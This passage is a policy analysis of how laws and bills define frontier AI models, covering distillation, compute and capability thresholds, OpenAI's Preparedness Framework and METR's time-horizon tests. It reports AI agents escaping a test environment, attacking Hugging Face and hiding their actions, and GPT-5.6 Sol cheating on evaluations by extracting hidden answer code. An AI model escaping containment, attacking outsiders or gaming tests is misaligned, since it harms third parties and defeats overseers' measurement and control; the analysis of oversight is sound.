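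The evidence on web tasks is thinner. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search and summarize, describes one project that trained a single model on 16,433 transcripts from cooperating agents, and another, WebThinker, that adds reinforcement learning after imitation. Imitation can go wrong when the student is much weaker than its teacher. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to copy GPT-4.1 on web searches and found that students trained this way can stall partway through a task.

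The software scores all come from a narrow kind of work that resembles the training problems, so they do not contradict the finding in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* about unfamiliar tasks. Reinforcement learning also changed how Song's model behaved. The imitation model tended to submit its repair earlier, while the model trained with reinforcement learning often worked for 120 to 140 turns, running tests and revising its code. This change may matter more than the 3.6 points to a regulator who worries about agents that persist at long tasks.

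### Where the teacher got its skill

The transcripts used for imitation usually come from a model trained with reinforcement learning, which *Skill-SD* (2026) calls the dominant way to train language-model agents on tasks with many turns. Imitation therefore transfers skill from one model to another, and the experiments do not show that developers could have produced that skill originally without reinforcement learning.

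The student also tends to stay below the teacher. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the teacher's performance as a ceiling. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, GLM-4.6 scored 60.8 percent and its student 49.5, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 50.5 and its student 46.6. In *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 5,016 transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.6 percent, against 62.3 for Claude. A student can match its teacher on a narrow subject. Shen and colleagues trained one on 8,000 transcripts about Django, a web framework, and it scored 52.2 percent on Django problems, compared with 51.2 for its teacher, though they put little confidence in that difference. They also say that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve a model that has no stronger teacher to copy.

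This limit makes a reinforcement learning trigger more useful than it appears from the scores alone. If the best agents need reinforcement learning, the trigger would still cover the developers who extend what agents can do, though it would miss those who catch up without it. An authority that wants early warning of new capabilities could accept that gap, but one that wants to know who has capable agents could not.

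A filing by the teacher's developer would not cover the student. Shen and colleagues released more than 200,000 transcripts, and the Claude transcripts used in *Kimi-Dev* came from a public dataset. Anyone can train on such data, and the teacher's developer has no way of knowing who does. The teacher's developer may also be outside the authority's jurisdiction. MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 come from Chinese companies, so a filing duty that exists only in American law might produce no filing for the teacher or the student.

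A teacher's own score also does not reliably predict how good its students will be. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) collected 8,100 successful transcripts from each of several teachers on a common set of tasks and trained the same student models on them. Some higher-scoring teachers produced weaker students. Shen and colleagues similarly found GLM-4.5-Air a much better teacher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two score about the same. They think this is partly because GLM-4.5-Air writes out its reasoning at greater length. When they removed the reasoning from its transcripts and kept only the tool calls, the student's score fell from 41 to 23 percent, roughly the untrained model's score.

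Where the skill came from also matters for the long-term planning proposal. Cohen's reason for exempting systems that imitate people does not apply to a student model that imitates an agent trained to maximize reward, because that agent may have learned strategies that no person demonstrated.

A drafter could close most of the gap by covering any training on records of multi-step tool use, whether people or models produced them. Without a minimum size, this rule would also cover a university group with a $2,000 budget. New York's legislature faced the same choice when it wrote a clause on distillation.

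### New York's distillation clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed the legislature in June 2025, required large developers to write and publish a safety protocol before releasing a "frontier model". It did not require them to declare training, but its definition of a frontier model depended partly on the training method. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model qualified if it used more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model also qualified if it was "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" that met that test and its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

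The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Training on agent transcripts fits the first part of the definition well. The rest is harder to apply:

- The teacher must be larger than the student. GLM-4.6, with 357 billion parameters, is clearly larger than a student with 32 billion, but *Cowork-Gym* uses a teacher of the same size as the student.
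- The student must have similar capabilities, but the act gave no measure. It is unclear whether a student that scores 49.5 percent is similar to a teacher that scores 60.8.
- The teacher must itself have passed the 10^26 and $100 million tests. A student's developer may have no way to find this out about a closed model.

Most of the cases fall below the act's $5 million cost floor, so these questions don't arise for them. The act counted only the compute for the final training run, at average American cloud prices, which left out the cost of running the teacher to produce transcripts. Shen and colleagues' $9,000 estimate for their stronger model includes that cost and is still less than one five-hundredth of the floor. *SWE-Next* (2026) trained its students on 3,700 transcripts from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini using eight A100 processors. At an assumed price of $2 per processor per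 hour, all eight would have to run for more than 35 years to cost $5 million.

The rule of thumb that Osogami cites gives a rough estimate of the compute for the imitation stage in the work by Song and colleagues. If all 60,000 examples were 80,000 tokens long and the model went through them five times, this stage would need about 5 × 10^21 operations. That would cost about $13,000, assuming each processor performs 3 × 10^14 operations per second and costs $3 per hour.

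None of these experiments would have come close to the floor unless a court counted the pretraining of the starting model as part of the student model's "final training run." Pretraining costs far more than imitation, and the act did not address whether to include it.

The clause was narrower still because the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company that made one distilled model for $6 million would have had a frontier model but no duties under the act. The clause would mainly have extended large developers' duties to the smaller models they distill from their own flagship models, and would have done little to reach the followers that a reinforcement learning trigger misses.

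The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, omits both the distillation clause and the cost thresholds, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the result as the final version. She objected to the bill as a whole, so her memorandum does not explain why the distillation clause was removed. The most likely reason is that the legislature adopted California's definition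 of a frontier model.

The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, but the definition does not mention compute spent on a teacher. By the estimate above, the imitation stage for Song's model used about one twenty-thousandth of that threshold.

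## American definitions that name dangerous capabilities

New York's final definition counts operations. Other American drafters have tried to define dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a nerve agent or escaping human control, and to attach legal duties to them. They did this in an executive order, a California bill and several bills in Congress. None of these texts is law today, and most relied on compute to decide which developers had duties.

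### Two definitions in one executive order

Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" twice. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces both definitions. To meet the broad one, a model needed broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also had to "generally" use self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of its own data, as models do in pretraining. Finally, it had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of such performance:

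- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The clause on evading control comes closest to the worry about agents, but it does not specify who does the evading. It covers a model that hides its actions from its operator and, arguably, a model that helps a person hide their own actions. The order also gave no test for any of the three abilities and no score that would count as "high".

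The definition covered a model with a dangerous ability even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching it. It also covered a model that lacked such an ability but could easily gain it through a little more training. That would matter for the software agents that small teams have trained by imitation for a few thousand dollars. But the definition's size condition excluded a model with 4 billion parameters, whatever the model could do.

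Companies developing these models, or showing an intent to, had to report to the government. The order left the Commerce Department to choose the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, an interim definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A model's capabilities did not affect whether a company had to report it. A company did not have to report a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations even if it was excellent at cyberattacks, but it did have to report a harmless one trained with 2 × 10^26.

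A count of operations was easier to check than "high levels of performance". According to the Institute for Law and AI, one reason for setting the threshold at 10^26 was that the most capable models had used about 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so any model above it would be unprecedented. The interim definition lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if it was also broadly capable, or designed for outputs in fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber operations. Any general-purpose model of that size is presumably broadly capable, so the capability condition would have excluded very few models. The bill also covered only models that users in the United States could access. This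 condition might have excluded more, because a company could have trained a very capable agent for its own use and stayed outside the definition.

### How one word changed California's bill

SB 1047 would have put safety duties on developers of "covered models" in California. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it used more than 10^26 operations or if its developer could reasonably expect it to match a 2024 model that used 10^26 operations on common benchmarks of general performance.

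The final version dropped the performance condition and added a price. A model now had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices when training began. An invented set of models shows how the two versions differ:

| Model | May 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $150 million | Covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $60 million after prices fall | Covered | Not covered |
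| 4 × 10^25 operations, $30 million, expected to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | Covered | Not covered |

The performance condition widened coverage because "or" joined it to the compute threshold, and the cost condition narrowed coverage because "and" did.

The gap would have grown over time because the May text fixed its level of performance at 2024, while developers keep finding ways to reach a given level with less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), matching the 2024 model would take about 4 × 10^24 operations in 2027 and 1.4 × 10^23 in 2030. The bill would have covered smaller and smaller developers without another vote.

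The cost floor has the opposite effect, raising the effective threshold as compute gets cheaper. The final text covers a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. In 2024 a 10^26 run already cost more than that, so the floor had no effect at first. If the price fell to $25 million for 10^26 operations, the effective threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amount.

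Supporters of the performance condition wanted the bill to stay effective as training became cheaper. Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly in response. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The cost floor, added to satisfy one group of critics, had made the bill more vulnerable to that objection. The May text would have only partly addressed it, since a model built for one dangerous specialty may do badly on general benchmarks.

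The final text did have a clause that could apply to some agentic training. It covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A large developer's reinforcement learning might use that many operations, but the imitation stage that Song and colleagues ran for software repair used roughly one six-thousandth of the threshold, by the estimate in the previous section.

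### Reporting an ability after someone finds it

On June 25, 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which drops the fixed compute number altogether. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and would designate the models and developers to be covered. A covered developer would then have seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that one of these has occurred:

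- behavior expressing an attempt by the model to evade oversight, deceive its testers, resist shutdown or get access it was not given
- theft of the model's weights, or signs that the model is trying to copy them out by itself
- an ability to materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- evidence that the model, unprompted, can automate or greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security
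- an ability to help people get weapons of mass destruction or explosives who could not otherwise do so
- a near miss that only luck or an outsider prevented

The Secretary could add to the list. Developers would have to report discovering a listed ability even if nobody had used it, so the bill sets a capability trigger as well as an incident rule. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, says the bill is needed because the United States has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with such systems. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that Commerce would consult developers when writing the thresholds, to keep the thresholds technically realistic.

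In practice the developer would measure its own models' capabilities. The bill does not require any particular test, so a developer could know less by testing less. The phrase "reasonably believes" limits willful ignorance, though the authority would have to use internal records to establish what the developer believed. Commerce could subpoena those records and fine a violator up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

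However, the bill gives developers an unusual reason to be candid. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use it to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. A developer whose model scores high on a cyber test would therefore lose little by reporting the score. This weakens a developer's motive to have its model underperform more than any change to the test would.

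The clause on evasive behavior excludes behavior that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, provided that the model is not in production use and the behavior does not indicate how it would behave in production. Without this exception, every laboratory that studies deception would be filing reports constantly. But a developer that sees a model resist shutdown in such a test has to decide whether the model would do the same in real use, and Cohen thinks these tests cannot show that.

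A case came up within weeks, in July, when agents broke out of a test environment in the incident that National Law Review describes. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) identifies the developer as OpenAI and the hacked company as the AI firm Hugging Face. OpenAI could perhaps have argued under the bill that a cyber evaluation is designed to elicit hacking, but that argument looks weak because the exercise was not designed to elicit an attack on an outside company, and the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Even so, the seven days would have begun only when OpenAI had reason to believe its agents were responsible.

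The bill handles skills copied from another model better than a reinforcement learning trigger does, because it covers anyone who trains a designated model or fine-tunes a covered model past a threshold, whatever technique they use. Commerce would still need to learn that the new model existed. The bill is also of little use for declaring a training run in advance, since starting a run triggers nothing and Commerce is unlikely to have designated a model still in training.

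In July, LegiScan's page for the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, listed one sponsor and no amendments, with the bill before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Moran also joined Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on a July bill about methods for shutting systems down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, a mid-September survey of pending bills, described substantive action as unlikely in the near term because the House was about to break until after the midterm elections.

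### Banning systems that surpass people

The most drastic proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, defined the banned system as one that exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Within three weeks, the wording had changed. The sponsors' release for the bill's introduction on September 23, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover a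 system with sufficient capabilities to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

The later wording is harder to meet. A model that equaled people at a few dozen kinds of office work might have met the September 3 definition, but to meet the later one it would have to beat them in more than half of all domains. The result depends on how the tester divides human thought into domains. Suppose the list is mathematics, programming, law, teaching, negotiation and caring for a patient, and a model is better than people at the first three. That is only half the domains, but if the tester splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, the model is better in five of eight. The tester must also decide whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist, and neither summary specifies a test or a comparison group.

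The part about disempowering humanity is even harder to apply. In principle, a tester could measure the ability to plan and carry out an overthrow without considering the system's intentions. But nobody can run the full test, and a simulated version has the weakness that Cohen describes.

The rest of the bill does not depend on such measurements. It would immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would have to submit plans before development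 and get final approval before public deployment.

That plan is the closest thing to a training declaration in any of these capability bills. If it applies to the same "advanced" systems as the pause, a developer would count operations to know whether to file, and the department would look at capabilities afterward. Agentic training of a smaller model would then need no plan. It is less clear whether a company would need one to fine-tune someone else's 10^25 model with very little extra compute.

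Casar also highlighted a ban on systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Such a list could give a regulator grounds to act before a system surpasses people. As summarized, though, the deception item is far too broad, because any chatbot that can write a convincing lie on request would qualify. The rules would need to account for whether a system deceives on its own initiative, and how often. In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

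The bill had no number when the sponsors unveiled it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has said he will encourage superintelligence. Some AI company employees support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who credits the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but wants a more measured approach. Casar acknowledged the objection that the United States should not impose a pause on itself without an international agreement.

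### A definition that moves with the frontier

Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation) that any fixed threshold based on the number of operations will soon be outdated. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when the executive order adopted the figure. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A rule meant for a handful of systems would then require audits and reports from many developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. It would also miss small models that gain a larger model's abilities through distillation and similar techniques.

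Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, write a definition. CAISI would consult the industry, base the definition on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. California's SB 53, by comparison, uses a fixed compute threshold and requires an annual reassessment.

Sexton (2026) reaches a similar view in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, though he is more favorable to compute, which he calls a workable proxy for now. He wants federal officials to be able to designate models by capability as more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. He also points out that products such as OpenAI Codex are agentic systems built around a model, so rules about models will not cover them. A capability definition would therefore have to state which scaffold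 testers should use.

Under the proposal, a model could drop out of the category without becoming less capable, a problem neither author resolves. Suppose the law covers every model within 10 points of the best score on an agreed test of cyberattacks. If the best model scores 60, the threshold is 50. If the best score reaches 80 a year later, the threshold rises to 70, and a model scoring 60 is no longer covered, although it can attack the same systems as before. Dropping older models keeps the category small, as Maldonado wants, and makes sense if defenses have improved or regulators now understand those models well enough. Otherwise, tying the definition to danger would require a fixed level of ability, and the number of covered models would grow as it does under a compute threshold.

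American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before changing a definition, which can take from several months to several years. Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a 2010 Department of Energy rule that counted motors of up to 3 horsepower as "small electric motors". Manufacturers sued, saying that anything above 1 horsepower was not small, and the department won because the court deferred to its reasonable interpretation. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, so a court today would decide for itself which reading was better. Congress can avoid this problem by expressly telling an agency to define the term, as Moran's bill does with its thresholds.

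The most serious objection to using a capability-based definition for a duty to declare training is that a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will meet the definition. A definition that changes over time makes this problem worse, because the threshold may depend on what competitors release during the run. A company might begin training a model it expects to be ordinary and find at the end that it should have filed six months earlier. It might also file for a model that the next update to the definition excludes.

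Maldonado's argument is about which models deserve special regulation, and a moving definition could serve that purpose at release. Using it before training would require a rule based on known facts instead of an uncertain forecast. For example, a developer could have to file whenever its last model was above the current threshold, or whenever it expects the new model to beat a published score that was above the threshold on the day training starts. Fixing the threshold on that day would remove the uncertainty about competitors, and established developers would know whether they had to file. A newcomer with no earlier model would still have only its own forecast, and Commerce would have to rely on it.

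## Disputes over how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol are

A rule based on what a model can do requires measuring its abilities, and the ability to work alone for long periods is especially hard to measure. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for agentic coding, without certain safeguards. Whether OpenAI had broken the law depended partly on an ability for which it had no reliable test. In June METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, applied a much better developed test to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three estimates, ranging from about 11 hours to more than 270.

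### The thresholds OpenAI set for itself

Some AI companies publish their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which drew partly on similar documents from Anthropic and Meta, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a High model and during the development of a Critical one. It had not yet specified the Critical safeguards, and it committed to halt development of any such model until it had.

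Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack when given only a general goal. If they substantially advance what such systems can do, the framework also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, which the 2024 congressional bill on dual-use models would not have covered.

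OpenAI assigns these levels by judgment as well as testing. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", and an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results along with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. An authority that used these levels to decide when training must be declared would therefore be relying on the developer's judgment.

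OpenAI has set no levels for autonomy because it lists "long-range autonomy" as a research category, a risk it wants to understand better before setting thresholds. It defines the term as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions that is enough to cause a High-level harm such as a major cyberattack. The model must also be able to manipulate people if the plan requires it.

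OpenAI's safety framework was voluntary until January 2026, when California's SB 53 began to require major AI companies to publish such a framework and follow it. OpenAI's own thresholds then became, in effect, legal triggers.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for any launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes this as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. To count as High, a model has to do well on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, although doing well is not proof. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. In one of them, Cyber Range, a model attacks a simulated network from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios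 in at least one of 16 tries, and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 8.

The High label led to the complaint. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, thought the label obliged OpenAI to guard against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. The group claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have done this. OpenAI replied that its framework requires those safeguards only when a model has both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the latter. OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous.

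The wording is in a table that describes each risk in one column and the required safeguards in another. For High cyber ability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in any "large-scale internal deployment". That column does not mention autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", comes from the risk column, which describes the danger that a model with both abilities could get around OpenAI's monitoring and leave the company unable to manage any other risk.

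Both sides can find support elsewhere in the document. Another table requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any area. This supports OpenAI's position, because this requirement would add little for cyber models if they all needed such safeguards anyway. It would still matter for biology, where the main table requires only security and protection against misuse. But the framework also lists a lack of autonomous ability among the claims that can be part of a case for misalignment safeguards. This suggests that OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.3-Codex was unable to act alone, but had to support that claim with evidence as part of its safeguards rather than treat it as a reason not to need any.

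Outside readers interpreted the safeguards column literally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High cyber ability, although it adds "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after the release that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's reading is possible but looks weaker than the literal one.

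The dispute mattered in practice because OpenAI could not claim to have the safeguards. It had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex for signs of misbehavior, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a review on the forum LessWrong, makes an argument that holds even on OpenAI's reading. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. It could not rule out long-range autonomy either, since it admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for it and relied on proxies such as the benchmark TerminalBench. By its own logic, it should have assumed that the model had both abilities. OpenAI told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on the proxies and that internal experts agreed. This doesn't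 answer the objection, because a model can have an ability it has not demonstrated, as OpenAI had accepted for cyberattacks.

The testers' evidence on autonomy was mixed. CAISI, the federal testing office, had early access and saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI noted signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the Cyber Range results. But the security firm Irregular found that the model often asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and had to be told to continue. The model also solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Aigazine, a secondhand source, reported that METR put the model's time horizon at about 6.5 hours. Even if that is accurate, OpenAI's framework had no time-horizon figure to compare it with.

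California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. According to Nolan, a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. According to the LessWrong review, a fine of that size probably would not delay a release by even a day, and the law penalized OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A company with a vaguer framework would have had less to violate.

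California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance in its caption. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the Attorney General's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The state could point to what the agents had done and did not need a score of their capabilities, but such evidence exists only after an incident.

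The attack also reopened the argument about thresholds. Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The founder cited, among other things, how independently it had operated. If they were right, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. As before, it was up to OpenAI to decide whether its model had reached the threshold.

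### How METR turns tasks into hours

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not the time the model takes. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

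The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. METR assembles software tasks that it can score as passed or failed, and finds or estimates how long each takes a skilled person.
2. An agent built on the model attempts the tasks, usually several times each.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.
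5. METR repeats the calculation on random resamples of the results, and the spread of answers gives a 95 percent confidence interval.

The curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. If *k* is 1 and *h* is 8 hours, the model would complete 80 percent of 2-hour tasks, 67 percent of 4-hour tasks, half of 8-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks.

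The estimate is most reliable when the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. Long tasks are scarce, partly because someone has to spend days doing each one to time it. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite. For example, if a suite has five tasks longer than 16 hours and a model has an even chance of completing each one, then on a single attempt at each, it will pass four or five 19 percent of the time and none or one another 19 percent of the time. So more than a third of the time, the results will make the model look much better or much worse than it is. With 50 such tasks, results that far off would almost never happen.

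A time horizon also measures something narrower than what OpenAI calls long-range autonomy. METR's suite consists of software tasks with a definite end, and it does not test whether an agent could manipulate a person or keep working while defenders tried to stop it. An accurate time horizon for GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore have been relevant to the dispute with the Midas Project, but it would not have settled it.

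### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than it had seen in any public model on the same scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

A simplified example shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. A model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its pass rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the tester discards the cheating attempts and scores only the other six, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Using the curve above with *k* at 1, these rates give horizons of about 7, 16 and 37 hours.

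The real differences were much larger. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it lost all its data on several informative long tasks, and the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos.

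Despite the uncertain time horizon, METR judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, along with the long-term trend, persuaded METR that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research. METR could make this judgment because it thought Sol was well short of the Critical threshold. The uncertainty would matter much more for a threshold close to Sol's real ability.

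Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether a model can do software work, because copying an answer does not show that the model can solve the problem. It makes less sense for a regulator worried about agents that get around controls, because a model's score then falls when it finds and exploits a weakness in the test. Counting cheating as success is no better, since reading a hidden answer takes far less ability than doing a task that would take a person weeks. Sol's ability at honest work could be above 11.3 hours, because it might have completed some of the tasks it cheated on if it had attempted them properly.

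METR can only mark down the cheating it finds, so a model that hid its cheating better would get a higher time horizon. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. Two testers using the same rule could therefore get different time horizons.

### Applying a 16-hour trigger

If a law required a declaration for any model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours or more, its drafters would need to decide how to treat cheating and whether the trigger applies to the central estimate or to one end of the interval. The table applies these choices to Sol and two other models that METR tested, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Mythos Preview. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, it reported "at least 16 hours", with an interval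 from 8.5 to 55 hours.

| Model and treatment of cheating | Central estimate | Interval | Covered by central estimate? | Covered by low end? | Covered by high end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
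| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 | No | No | No |

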